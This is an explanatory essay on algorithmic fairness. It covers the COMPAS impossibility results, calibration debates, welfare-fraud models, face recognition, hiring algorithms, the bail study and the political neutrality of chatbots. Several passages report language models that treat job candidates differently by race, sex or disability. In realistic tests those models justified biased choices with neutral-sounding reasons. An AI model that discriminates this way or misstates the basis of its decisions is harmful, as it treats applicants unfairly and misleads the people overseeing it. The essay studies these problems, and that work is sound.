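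In Broward County the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so if a program's flags were equally reliable for both groups, at least one type of error rate had to differ between them. Chouldechova uses a deliberately simple sentencing rule to show how this could harm defendants. Everyone with a flag serves 12 months, and everyone else serves 6. By ProPublica's figures, Black defendants who would not have reoffended would then serve about 1.3 months longer, on average, than white defendants who would not have reoffended. If a flag brought help instead of punishment, the same error rates would give those Black defendants an advantage.

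The equation also helps in judging the effect of an error in ProPublica's data. *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that the data contained too many reoffenders, and that correcting this lowers the overall reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. The false positive and false negative rates hardly change, because each is calculated only among people with the same outcome. If these rates stay at ProPublica's 32% and 37% for all defendants, the equation gives a predictive value of about 52%, down from 61%. The error therefore made COMPAS's predictive value look higher than it was, and correcting it does not undermine ProPublica's complaint about unequal error rates.

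A more serious doubt is that the base rates measure arrests rather than crimes. Chouldechova notes that American police solved only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015. If police catch reoffenders from one group more often, the groups' true rates of reoffending may be closer than the recorded rates, or even equal. If they are equal, the measures of fairness conflict only when they are calculated from arrest records.

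### The theorem about scores

A flag hides the difference between a score of 5 and a score of 10. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, therefore studied the scores themselves. They considered three conditions:

- *Calibration within groups.* The scores are calibrated for each group separately.
- *Balance for the positive class.* People who have the outcome get the same average score in each group.
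- *Balance for the negative class.* People who don't have the outcome get the same average score in each group.

The two balance conditions extend the idea of equal error rates from flags to scores. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a score can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or the prediction is perfect.

The city and the county show why. If 100 people have a calibrated score of 30%, their scores add up to 30, and 30 of them reoffend. The same is true at every level, so the scores in each place add up to its number of reoffenders. Let *x* be the average score of people who don't reoffend, and *y* the average score of people who do. If both balance conditions hold, *x* and *y* are the same in both places:

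City: 500x + 500y = 500

County: 800x + 200y = 200

These simplify to x + y = 1 and 4x + y = 1, so *x* must be 0 and *y* must be 1. This means every reoffender scores 100% and everyone else scores 0%. Any imperfect score must violate one of the conditions. For example, if it is calibrated and reoffenders average 60% in both places, everyone else must average 40% in the city and 10% in the county.

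When the base rates are equal, the two equations are the same, and many values of *x* and *y* satisfy them. For example, giving everybody the base rate as their score meets all three conditions, but the scores then can't be used to tell people apart.

Four teams reached results of this kind independently in 2016, and ProPublica reported them under the headline *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say*. Kleinberg and colleagues wrote, more carefully, that almost any set of risk scores is open to "natural criticisms on the grounds of bias". They added that this applies equally to scores that people produce without a computer, which would include a judge's own estimates of risk.

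### Coins in two rooms

If these measures are all genuine norms, an imperfect score for groups with unequal base rates must violate at least one of them and so be biased according to that norm. Johnson accepts something like this, and treats the dispute over recidivism scores as a continuation of the older argument about inductive risk. But the theorem proves only that the three equalities can't all hold for such a score, so the claim that fairness requires all three needs a separate argument.

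Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that the conflict between measures of fairness does not make fair prediction impossible. He looks for a prediction that is obviously fair and then checks which measures it violates. In his example, each person gets a random coin marked with its true chance of landing heads, and then goes at random to one of two rooms. The predictor reads the mark, uses it as the person's score, and predicts heads if it is above 50%. He also supposes that the coins land heads exactly as often as their marks indicate.

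| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 marked 75%, 8 marked 12.5% | 10 marked 60%, 10 marked 40% |
| Heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Predictions of heads that are right | 75% | 60% |
| Wrong predictions | 4 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Average score of people whose coin lands heads | 69% | 52% |

No one could predict more accurately, and the predictions don't depend on which room a coin is in. Yet the predictor violates ten of the eleven measures that Hedden considers, all but calibration within groups, even though the rooms have equal base rates. The error rates differ because room B is full of nearly fair coins, and anyone would make more mistakes in predicting those.

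Hedden concludes that none of the ten is necessary for fairness. His claim covers only unfairness to individuals because of their group, and only in the predictions themselves, which people may still use unfairly. He accepts that violating one of the ten can still be evidence that something else is wrong. If a fair prediction has unjust consequences, he thinks the best remedy may be to change something other than the prediction, for example through criminal justice reform, reparations or a different threshold for each group.

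An obvious objection is that people differ from coins in ways that matter to fairness. Hedden grants that race, unlike a room, is a basis of historical oppression and affects both how people behave and what is on their records. He answers that one case is enough to show that a condition isn't necessary. That is logically correct, but the coin predictor is fair partly because his example leaves out everything people complain about. The mark on a coin is that coin's true chance. A defendant's score is based on other people's records and on features that a developer chose, and it may be wrong for a whole group, which a coin's mark can't be. Unequal error rates are therefore no evidence against the coin predictor, which we already know is fair, but they are a reason to investigate COMPAS.

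### What calibration leaves out

Hedden defends the one surviving measure, calibration, by arguing that a score should be equally good evidence whoever receives it. If a score of 70% meant a 70% risk for one group and 50% for another, a judge would have reason to treat people with the same score differently. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, replies that calibration cannot ensure that a score is equally good evidence for everyone, because each person belongs to many groups. In her example, Emily, a 20-year-old white woman, has a score of 8 out of 10, which is calibrated by race and by age but not by sex.

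| Group to which Emily belongs | Share with a score of 8 who have the outcome |
|---|---|
| White people | 80% |
| 20-year-olds | 80% |
| Women | 67.5% |
| White women aged 20 | 70% |

Calibration by race gives no reason to prefer the 80% figure for Emily to the other two. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. A person belongs to many groups with different rates, and it is unclear which rate applies to her. Calibrating the score for more groups would help, but Hu points out that only a perfect predictor is calibrated for every group. For any imperfect score, someone could define a group made up of the people it gets wrong.

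COMPAS was roughly calibrated by race but not by sex. Of the people it rated high-risk, 61.2% of men and 47.5% of women reoffended, by ProPublica's estimates. Northpointe sold a separate version for women, but Broward County did not use it. A judge there who was reassured by the calibration by race would still have overestimated the risk that many women, Black and white, would reoffend.

Hu also discusses a more modest defence, on which calibration is a guarantee about groups as a whole. This guarantee is still useful because a prison service can check whether the score meets it and correct the score if it doesn't, as Broward County could have done for women. It does not ensure that two people with the same score are equally likely to reoffend.

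*Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* goes further and denies that fairness requires calibration at all. It argues that people don't regard a lack of calibration as unfair in ordinary hiring, and that it is hard to see why algorithms should be different. The comparison is open to doubt. If women whom interviewers rate "strong" go on to succeed more often than men with the same rating, many people would suspect the interviewers of demanding more from women.

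Calibration can also be too easy to achieve. A program that gave everyone in the city a score of 50% and everyone in the county 20% would be perfectly calibrated for both. With a threshold of 30%, it would flag all 1,000 people from the city, including the 500 who would have stayed out of trouble, and nobody from the county.

### Comparing errors or comparing thresholds

The legal scholar Deborah Hellman defended comparing error rates in 2020. According to Hedden, Hellman looks at the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate. If a parole board is more worried about wrongly detaining people from one group than from another, the ratio will tend to differ between the two groups. For COMPAS, the ratio was 1.6 for Black defendants and 0.5 for white defendants, so the program's mistakes tended to be too severe for Black defendants and too lenient for white ones.

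Hellman treats a difference in the ratio as possible evidence of unfairness, not as proof. This caution is necessary because the same 50% threshold produces a ratio of 3 in Hedden's room A and 1 in room B. The ratio is 1 in the invented city and 0.25 in the county. An auditor who finds unequal ratios still has to find out whether someone weighed the errors differently or the groups had different risks. Her measure is most useful when a board gives no scores or thresholds, because an auditor can then examine only its decisions and their outcomes.

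Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel prefer to compare thresholds directly. The best threshold depends only on the relative cost of the two errors, so a court that uses the same threshold for everyone weighs those errors the same way for everyone. In a newspaper article about COMPAS, they and two colleagues called the core of the dispute an ethical question about what fairness means (Corbett-Davies et al., 2016). Goel later set out their criticism of the usual measures in a talk abstract printed in *Measuring Fraud and Fairness*. He wrote that requiring equal error rates, or forbidding the use of race and similar traits, can harm the groups these rules are meant to protect, and that calibration gives little assurance that decisions are equitable. He would rather treat people who pose similar risks similarly.

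Requiring equal error rates could do harm. If the invented program flagged only 125 people in the city to match the county's false positive rate, it would miss 225 more reoffenders there, and many of their victims would probably live in the city too. A rule against using race can also do harm in medicine. *Designing equitable algorithms* reports a calculation in which a diabetes screening model that doesn't use race and ethnicity would deny screening to nearly 14% of Asian patients who could expect to benefit from it. The same model would screen about 9% of white patients who could expect to be worse off for it.

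The case for a single threshold is strong when the risk scores are accurate and detailed. It is weaker when they are crude, as in the program that gives everyone in the city 50%, because "similar risk" then means little more than "same address". Even good scores leave one complaint unanswered. Nathan Srebro, who helped to develop the demand for equal error rates, told ProPublica that without it one group ends up "paying the price for the uncertainty". City residents who would never have reoffended are detained more often than their counterparts in the county, through no fault of their own. A government might owe them something, such as shorter detention or a quick review, even if it keeps one threshold for everyone.

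### How close a score can come

The theorem concerns exact equality, which real data rarely show, so Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version. A score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or the prediction is nearly perfect. The closer the score comes, the closer the base rates must be to equal or the prediction to perfect. In most real cases, then, a score must miss at least one condition by more than a tiny amount, but the result doesn't show by how much.

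Chouldechova's equation gives a better idea. Rearranged, it becomes

PPV/(1 − PPV) = p/(1 − p) × (1 − FNR)/FPR

If a program's error rates are equal for two groups, the odds that a flag is right differ between the groups by the same factor as the odds of reoffending. In ProPublica's data that factor was about 1.6, so if flags were right for 59% of white defendants, they would have to be right for about 70% of Black defendants. Chouldechova tried equalizing the error rates on the real scores by changing how the program interpreted them. ProPublica reports that the share of flags that were right rose from 63% to 69% for Black defendants and stayed at 59% for white defendants. For the invented city and county the factor is four, so if 60% of flags were right in the county, 86% would have to be right in the city.

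A ten-point gap in predictive value would have allowed equal error rates in Broward County. Chouldechova found that even a five-point gap allows a wide range of error-rate combinations. But the usual way to reach them is to set a different threshold for each group, so a Black and a white defendant with the same score may be treated differently. Chouldechova accepted this and told ProPublica that equal outcomes would require treating people differently. County officials said they had made no changes.

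A program can also equalise error rates by making things worse for the group that was doing better. It could raise the county's false positive rate from 10% to 40% by wrongly flagging another 240 people there. The rates would then match, but nobody in the city would be better off. Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, worked out the best decisions available under various fairness requirements and identified cases in which the requirements left some subgroups significantly worse off. Making one group worse off can satisfy a rule that requires only equal rates, just as a real improvement can, so an auditor needs to look at each group's rates as well as the gap between them.

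Settling for approximate equality can also leave a choice of models. Singh and Castillo's 78 models for RisCanvi were about equally accurate and had similar gaps in error rates, so a prison service could choose among them by other qualities, including how often a high-risk label is right for each group. It could not expect the label to be right equally often for every group, because if young prisoners reoffend more often than old ones and the error rates are the same for both, the label will be right more often for the young.

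## Documented bias, and how machines compare with people

The theorems show that an imperfect score usually has to break some norm of fairness, but they don't show which norms real systems have broken, or how badly. COMPAS wrongly flagged Black defendants more often than white ones, and the American health score underrated Black patients' needs. Welfare offices, police forces and employers have had other problems, and some have tried to fix those they found. But evidence that a machine is biased doesn't show that it is more biased than the official, judge or recruiter it replaces, who may do worse on the same cases.

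### Welfare fraud in the Netherlands

From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a risk model to choose which childcare benefit applications its staff should check. One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. In 2020, the Dutch Data Protection Authority found the use of this indicator unlawful and discriminatory. The violation was the use of nationality itself, so the regulator did not have to show that the model wrongly flagged foreigners more often than citizens.

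The model was only part of the scandal. Officials demanded that parents repay whole years of benefits over small paperwork mistakes, and tens of thousands of parents got into difficulty. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), staff who checked high-scoring files didn't know why the model had given them high scores. Officials also selected people by nationality without using the model when they suspected organised fraud. The tax authority stopped using the model, and the government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

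Amsterdam tried to build a welfare model that would be fair from the start. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes the program, Smart Check, which gave applications a risk score based on municipal records of addresses, family composition, income, assets and earlier claims. The city tested whether the model wrongly flagged some groups more often than others. Rainforest Journalism Fund's *Inside Amsterdam's 'Responsible' Algorithm* (2025) reports that the tests revealed bias and the city revised the model. When officials tried the new version on real applications, some biases remained, including one against women, and the city scrapped the system.

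Guo and Geiger (2025) ask in *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* whether such programs can ever be fair. One failure can't answer that, but it shows a weakness in this kind of repair. Developers adjust a model until its errors are even among the people in their test data. If the women who apply next year differ from the women in the old files, the errors may become uneven again. The pilot also showed, before the city had relied on the model for years, that it was not effective, so Amsterdam would have had little reason to keep it even if its errors had been evenly distributed.

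### Face recognition

Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's *Gender Shades* (2018) tested three commercial programs that guessed a person's gender from a photograph, using 1,270 pictures of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. Each program misclassified at most 0.8% of the lighter-skinned men, but all three did far worse on darker-skinned women. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini published a retest in 2019.

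| Company | Error rate for darker-skinned women, 2018 study | Retest |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |

The companies got much closer to the standard of equal accuracy within about a year. The retest used the same photographs, so the gains on other photographs may have been smaller.

Police and border agencies mostly use a different kind of program, which decides whether two photographs show the same person. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 such programs. Many produced false matches 10 to 100 times as often for some groups as for others, and the rates were particularly high for African and East Asian faces. Several programs from China did not have high rates for East Asian faces, which suggests that the training photographs were at least part of the cause. The most accurate programs tended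 to have smaller gaps between groups.

Britain's National Physical Laboratory tested a facial recognition program that police were still using in 2025 to search their national database. At one setting, when the person in the photograph was not in the database, the program returned a false match in 0.04% of searches for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men.

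One way to reduce the bias was to require a closer resemblance before the program reported a match. The Guardian reported in December 2025 that police chiefs had ordered this change but reversed it a month later, because the share of searches that produced a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%. They knew the change reduced bias but decided that the lost leads mattered more. The Home Office said it had bought a replacement program with no statistically significant bias.

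### Job applicants who played games

American employment regulators use the four-fifths rule to decide which hiring practices need scrutiny. A practice fails if one group's selection rate is less than 80% of the highest group's rate and chance is unlikely to explain the gap. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) applied the rule to pymetrics, which screened job applicants for large employers. Their data cover 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people for 1,746 positions at 156 employers, between December 2018 and December 2022.

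Applicants played 12 or 16 online games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees in the role from that of random people in its database. The model recommended applicants who scored above 50%. Bommasani and colleagues believe employers rejected most of the applicants it didn't recommend without looking at them, since the average position drew 2,404 applications.

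Researchers at pymetrics had already checked the recommendations from all positions together and found nothing that would prompt an investigation. Bommasani and colleagues got the same result when they pooled the data, with the models recommending 58.3% of White applicants, the highest rate of the four main groups. But when they examined each position separately, some positions failed the check.

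| | Asian applicants | Black applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended, all positions pooled | 53.3% | 52.5% |
| Ratio to the White rate | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Positions that failed the four-fifths rule | 5.3% | 10.6% |
| Applications to those positions | 115,317 | 39,986 |
| As a share of the group's applications | 14.7% | 25.9% |
| Extra recommendations if the group had matched the top rate there | 29,320 | 11,513 |

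At the positions that failed, Asian applicants received about 25 fewer recommendations per 100 applications than they would have at the top group's rate. When all positions are pooled, the same shortfall is spread over the roughly 782,000 applications that Asian applicants submitted, and it falls to fewer than four per 100.

Pooling can also cancel out gaps that run in opposite directions. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* gives the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs and rarely for finance jobs. Suppose it recommends 60 of 100 Black applicants and 40 of 100 White applicants for warehouse jobs, and the reverse for finance jobs. Both groups then have a pooled rate of 50%, although the tool fails the rule for each type of job. New York City requires bias audits of hiring software, but its official example calculation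 appears to merge all the data, so an auditor who followed it could miss both gaps.

The norm here is roughly equal selection rates, which is different from accuracy. Bommasani and colleagues could not measure how well the rejected applicants would have done the work, so an employer might be able to defend a gap by showing that the games measure something the job requires. Under American law, failing the rule can be enough to start an investigation, but it doesn't prove the employer acted illegally. The figures may be too low, since about 60% of applicants did not state their race.

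Pymetrics had aimed to remove such gaps from every model. Outside researchers, whom it funded, confirmed that it had done so when training the seven models they inspected. Gaps still appeared when the models were used, perhaps because the applicants for a particular job differed from the people in the company's tests, which would be the same weakness as in Amsterdam.

### Why résumé experiments disagree

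Real applicants differ in more than their race, so researchers also run experiments in which the same work history appears under different names. The norm in these experiments is that identical records should get identical treatment. In 2004 Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan reported that résumés with typically White names got 50% more replies from American employers than the same résumés with typically Black names. Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large companies and in 2022 reported a gap of 1.6 percentage points within employers.

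In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (2024), Wilson and Caliskan found a similar bias in embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that a computer can find the résumés that best match a job. According to *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), White-associated names did better in 85% of their comparisons, and Black men were at a disadvantage in up to 100% of cases.

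A year later, Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, got the opposite result with models that answer questions, including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In a simple test with an instruction to avoid bias, the models treated the names almost equally. When Karvonen and Marks added realistic details, such as a company's description of its culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared in interview rates, consistently favouring Black and female candidates.

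Part of the explanation is the models' age. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models the same 24,024 pairs of candidates. The candidates in each pair differed only in whether their name was typically Black or typically White. GPT-3.5, the only model from 2023, chose just the White candidate in 953 pairs and just the Black candidate in 443, a gap of 2.1 percentage points across all pairs. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no clear gap. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, had no detectable gap by race or sex.

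The second phase of training, in which people or other models grade answers, seems to have caused the change. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, compared ten models with versions of them that had not gone through this phase. Qualifications and identity had little effect on the earlier versions. The second phase made the models much more sensitive to both, increasing the advantages of female and Black candidates about fivefold and making the penalty for disabled candidates about two and a half times as large.

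The 2024 and 2025 results probably differ largely because Wilson and Caliskan's models were designed to match texts, while Karvonen and Marks's had learned which answers people approve of. The tests also differed, so this explanation isn't certain. *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (2024) found that a GPT model scored women's résumés higher but Black men's lower.

The direction also depends on what the employer asks for. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) had five models estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, each in male and female versions. All five gave the men higher estimates, by 1.0% to 2.8%. Some of the gap came from wording, because the male versions used adjectives such as "decisive" and the female versions used words such as "empathetic". When both versions used the same adjectives, a male name, title and pronouns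 still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert. A lower estimate for women might accurately forecast what employers pay, but an employer who used it to set an offer would still be treating identical records differently.

Results from one country may not hold in another. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tested 18 models on résumés from Singapore that had no names. The models could still infer ethnicity from the languages listed and gender from the hobbies, and they favoured men who seemed Chinese or Caucasian over women who seemed Malay or Indian. Deleting names therefore does not reliably prevent bias.

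Written instructions against bias did not work in Karvonen and Marks's realistic tests either, and the models' explanations gave neutral reasons for biased decisions. Karvonen and Marks got better results by editing the models' internal computations. They recorded the numbers a model computes while reading about Black and White people, found the direction in which the two averages differ, and moved every applicant to the midpoint. If the averages along that direction were 2 and 4, every applicant would get 3. This brought the gaps below 2.5 points in every test and usually below one point, but it slightly reduced some models' scores on a general knowledge test. An employer that only rents access to a model usually can't make this change itself.

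### Comparing models with employers

Wang and colleagues also compared their results with decades of experiments in which researchers sent fictitious applications to human employers. Each figure shows how much more or less often the first group got a positive answer than the second.

| Groups compared | Human employers | Language models after full training |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | +4% | +13% |
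| Black and White candidates | −32% | +9% |
| Disabled and non-disabled candidates | −41% | −6% |

By the norm of equal treatment, the models did better than employers on race and disability but worse on sex. The comparison is not exact, because the employers had real jobs to fill, while the models judged generated profiles that stated each candidate's identity outright. A model may well behave differently when it has to infer race from a name or a college. Still, the gap between a nine-point advantage and a 32-point penalty is large enough that the details of the test seem unlikely to explain all of it.

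### The New York bail study

Identical résumés can test equal treatment, but they can't show who makes more accurate decisions, because nobody hires the invented candidates. Bail decisions have real outcomes. Jon Kleinberg, who helped prove the theorem about risk scores, and four colleagues studied them in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018). After an arrest in New York City, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. State law told judges to consider only the risk that the defendant would fail to return to court.

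The researchers trained a model on hundreds of thousands of past cases and simulated what would have happened if the court had followed it. The court could have reduced failures to appear by up to 24.7% while jailing the same number of people, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in failures to appear. In the simulations, the court could make such gains while also reducing the share of Black and Hispanic people among those in jail. Judges had released nearly half of the defendants whom the model placed in the riskiest 1%.

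Nobody knows whether a jailed defendant would have come back to court. Jailed defendants may also be riskier than released ones who look the same on paper, because the judge may have noticed something in the courtroom that the records omit. The researchers partly avoided this problem by using differences in leniency between judges, to whom the court assigns cases more or less at random.

| | Released | Failed to appear |
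|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge | 90 | 18 |
| Strict judge | 80 | 15 |
| Lenient judge's releases, without the ten highest scores | 80 | 12 |

The strict judge jails ten more people than the lenient one, which prevents three failures. The model picks its ten from people the lenient judge released, whose outcomes are all on record, and jailing them would have prevented six failures. This is good evidence that the model ranks those defendants better than the strict judge does.

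But the method only works for jailing more people than a lenient judge would. The model would release some defendants whom judges jailed, so the estimate that the city could jail up to 41.9% fewer people depends on guesses about what those defendants would have done if released. These guesses are based on similar defendants who went free, and could be wrong if judges knew things about the jailed defendants that aren't in the data.

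The label was also unusually reliable, because a court knows who failed to turn up. Records of new arrests, which a parole board might rely on, depend partly on where the police were looking. So the study supports the claim that a machine can be more accurate and jail fewer people from minorities, but the support is strongest where the outcome is clear and the machine can learn from many people's decisions.

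### Stereotypes about invented groups

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, tested language models on a hiring game in which the player learns only from its own decisions. Psychologists had already tried the game on people. The player recommends workers for 40 jobs in an imaginary town, from lawyer to dishwasher. Each job has one applicant from each of four invented groups, the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. The player picks one applicant and learns whether the choice succeeded. In the standard version, every choice has a 90% chance of success, regardless of job or group.

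Both people and models began steering particular groups into particular kinds of work. Yildirim (2026), in *AI Tends to Develop New Stereotypes to Base Hiring Decisions On*, explains that people who hired a member of one group, the Tufa, as a doctor and got a bad result were unlikely to try another Tufa doctor. In the first version of the paper, models scored 1.39 and people 0.84 on an index of how strongly players sorted the groups. Newer and larger models generally sorted more than older ones, and OpenAI's o3 sorted the most of the 15 models tested.

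Sorting by stereotype doesn't lower the player's expected score. Any way of filling the 40 jobs brings 36 successes on average, so a player who wants only points has no reason to stop sending Tufa to the same kind of job. The sorting also keeps the player from finding out that the stereotype is false, because nobody sees how the three rejected applicants would have done. Similarly, nobody sees what a jailed defendant would have done if released. But the bail model could learn from the decisions of many judges, and a defendant jailed by one judge often resembled someone another had released, whereas a model playing the game can learn only from its own 40 choices.

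Asking the models to be fair helped only a little in most cases, but a bonus for variety worked much better. The first worker from a group in a given type of job earned an extra point, the second half a point, the third a third of a point, and so on. For ten jobs of one type, hiring from a single group would earn a bonus of about 2.9 points, while spreading the jobs as evenly as possible would earn about 6.7. With this bonus, almost all the models sorted less than people who had the same incentive, and less than a player choosing at random.

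Wu and colleagues point out that such a bonus can lead to fewer good hires if the groups actually differ in their chances of success, for example because of education. Information about applicants can help without leading to fewer good hires. In a similar game about placing refugees in cities, most models sorted people by ethnic group less when they also had each person's age and education. Hair colour and tattoo shape reduced the sorting less.

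The result is strong evidence against the idea that a model without inherited prejudices would be unbiased, since neither people nor models could have started with prejudices about the Tufa. It is weaker evidence about recruiters, who see full applications and don't usually learn within seconds whether a hire worked out. The risk would be greatest for an employer that let a chatbot keep choosing staff and learning from its own choices.

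### Correcting a machine, and errors on a large scale

The economist Sendhil Mullainathan worked on the 2004 résumé experiment, the health score study and the bail study. In a 2019 newspaper article, he argued that biased algorithms are easier to fix than biased people. Measuring employers' bias had taken months of sending out applications, and the results still could not show what any particular recruiter was thinking. To find the fault in the health score, he and his colleagues needed only its records, and they could then train a version with a better label.

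Later studies support him on measurement. Bommasani and colleagues could check how 939 real applicants would have fared with each of 495 pymetrics models, which no one could do with 495 recruiters. Gao and colleagues could give every model the same pairs of candidates. A person who sees the same résumé twice under different names may notice that only the name has changed, or may be in a different mood the second time.

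But outsiders can do this only if they have access. Bommasani and colleagues depended on an agreement with pymetrics that gave them the data until the end of 2025, and they fear that their results will discourage other companies from sharing data. An audit can also check the wrong thing, as the pooled ones did. Courts may force more disclosure. Gao and colleagues report that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, which sells screening software to many large companies, must face claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. One such case can challenge decisions that many employers made with the same software.

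The same concentration makes errors harder for applicants to escape. Suppose that ten employers each interview 30% of applicants for similar jobs.

| | Ten recruiters decide independently | All ten use one model |
|---|---|---|
| Average interviews per applicant | 3 | 3 |
| Applicants who get no interview | 3% | 70% |

Every employer interviews as many people as before, but in the last column the same 30% get all the interviews. The pattern is much milder in the pymetrics data. Of the people who applied for four positions, 10% were recommended for none, whereas about 3% would have been if the models had rejected people independently at their average rate of 41.8%. Of those who applied for ten positions, 4% were recommended for none. Bommasani and colleagues also found 42 models that served more than one company.

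Some of this clustering would occur without shared software, because a weak applicant may do badly with ten independent recruiters too. Bommasani and colleagues answer that rejections in the experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters were no more clustered than chance would predict. But that comparison is limited, because Kline, Rose and Walters had designed their fictitious applicants to be about equally appealing, so hardly any were weak enough to be rejected everywhere. In the pymetrics data too, even the least successful of the 939 applicants would have got a recommendation from 52 of the 495 models. Still, applicants would have had to try 25 positions to bring the chance of complete rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models had made independent decisions.

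Using different vendors may not help much if their products share the same bias. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) compared language models from ten providers and found that later training had made them 3.6% less likely to choose older workers. It estimates that 12.2% to 21.7% of applicants would be excluded across the market, depending on their demographic group. Human discrimination varies more between employers. Wang and colleagues note that a minority of employers account for much of it, so an applicant who meets a prejudiced recruiter has a reasonable chance of meeting a fairer one elsewhere.

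The best reply to the worry about scale is that a correction can spread as widely as an error. If a vendor corrects a model that a hundred employers use, it corrects a hundred hiring processes, faster than any training course for recruiters could. But the vendor has to know about the error first, and further training can also make a bias worse, as it did with the penalty for disabled candidates. Wang and colleagues looked for a cause in the one family of models whose training data were fully public. In the safety part of those data, examples defending the equal standing of disabled people were 34% less common than similar examples about gender, and 40% less common than those about race.

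## Whether a language model can be politically neutral

The second phase of training, which changed how language models treat job applicants, also shapes how they answer questions about abortion, taxes or immigration. Since bias is a departure from some norm, a developer who wants to remove political bias first has to decide what a neutral answer would be. At least five definitions are in use:

- *Refusal.* The model declines to answer political questions.
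- *Equal space.* The model gives each side the same room.
- *Expert consensus.* The model reports what most specialists believe.
- *Midpoint.* The model takes a position in the middle of public opinion.
- *Acceptance.* The model gives an answer that people on opposed sides accept as fair.

The question "Should the government tax carbon emissions?" shows how these definitions differ, because it mixes facts with values. Economists can estimate how much a given tax would cut emissions and which households would pay most, but their expertise doesn't settle how much people today owe to people born in 2100. A model that refuses to answer withholds the estimates along with any opinion. A model that follows expert consensus can give the estimates, but goes beyond the experts' knowledge if it also recommends a tax. The midpoint might be a moderate tax, which is itself a policy that people on both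 sides oppose. The equal space and acceptance definitions work better here, since users can read a good case for each side and make up their own minds.

Whether human activity is causing climate change is a question of fact, and the evidence overwhelmingly shows that it is. For this question, following expert consensus gives the best answer, while giving both sides equal space makes a fringe view look like an equal side in an open debate. If one camp thinks people caused all the warming and the other thinks they caused none, the midpoint is that people caused half, which neither camp believes and the evidence contradicts. Refusing to answer keeps a well-established fact from the user. Finding an answer that both sides accept may also be impossible, because some people who doubt the science will reject any accurate answer.

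A developer could use expert consensus for facts and equal space for values, but somebody has to decide which questions are which, and many controversial ones involve both facts and values. The political midpoint also varies between countries. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* placed seven chatbots on a partisan scale using American political quizzes, while University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) describes a test that used statements from Danish election quizzes. A model in the middle of one country's scale could easily be off-centre on the other's.

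### The argument that neutrality is impossible

*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) defines neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others, and argues that no AI system can fully achieve it. A model that answers has to select some facts and leave out others. If a user asks how much of the budget should go to schools and the model replies only that the present share is 30%, the user may take this as support for keeping it at 30%. Refusing to answer doesn't avoid the problem, because inaction tends to favour whichever side is already stronger. For example, a chatbot that won't tell members of a minority what their rights are leaves them worse off, even though it has expressed no opinion.

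Moderation is itself a political position, so a model that keeps to the middle of the political spectrum is still not neutral. Even the wish to be neutral rests on values such as tolerance, which some movements reject. Training can also introduce bias, because the text a model learns from may lean one way, and so may the people who grade its answers. Since a model's output is partly random, a model that is balanced on average will still give some slanted answers.

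These arguments show that no answer is neutral in every sense, but not that all answers are equally slanted. A chatbot that sets out the case for and against a carbon tax favours the tax less than one that writes only the case for it. Fisher and colleagues make this point themselves, quoting the philosopher Joseph Raz that neutrality "can be a matter of degree", and propose eight ways to approximate neutrality.

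| Technique | What happens | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model declines to answer | Frustrates users, sometimes over harmless questions |
| Avoidance | The model gives related facts but no direct answer | Can confuse users or hint at an opinion |
| Reasonable pluralism | The model presents every reasonable view | Long answers, and somebody has to decide what is reasonable |
| Output transparency | The model labels a slanted answer as slanted | The answer can still influence people |
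| Uniform neutrality | The model treats all users and parties alike | No tailoring to the user |
| Reflective neutrality | The model adopts the user's own slant | Reinforces what users already believe |
| System transparency | The developer publishes the model's general slant | The slant remains |
| Neutrality through diversity | Companies offer models with different slants | Most current models lean the same way |

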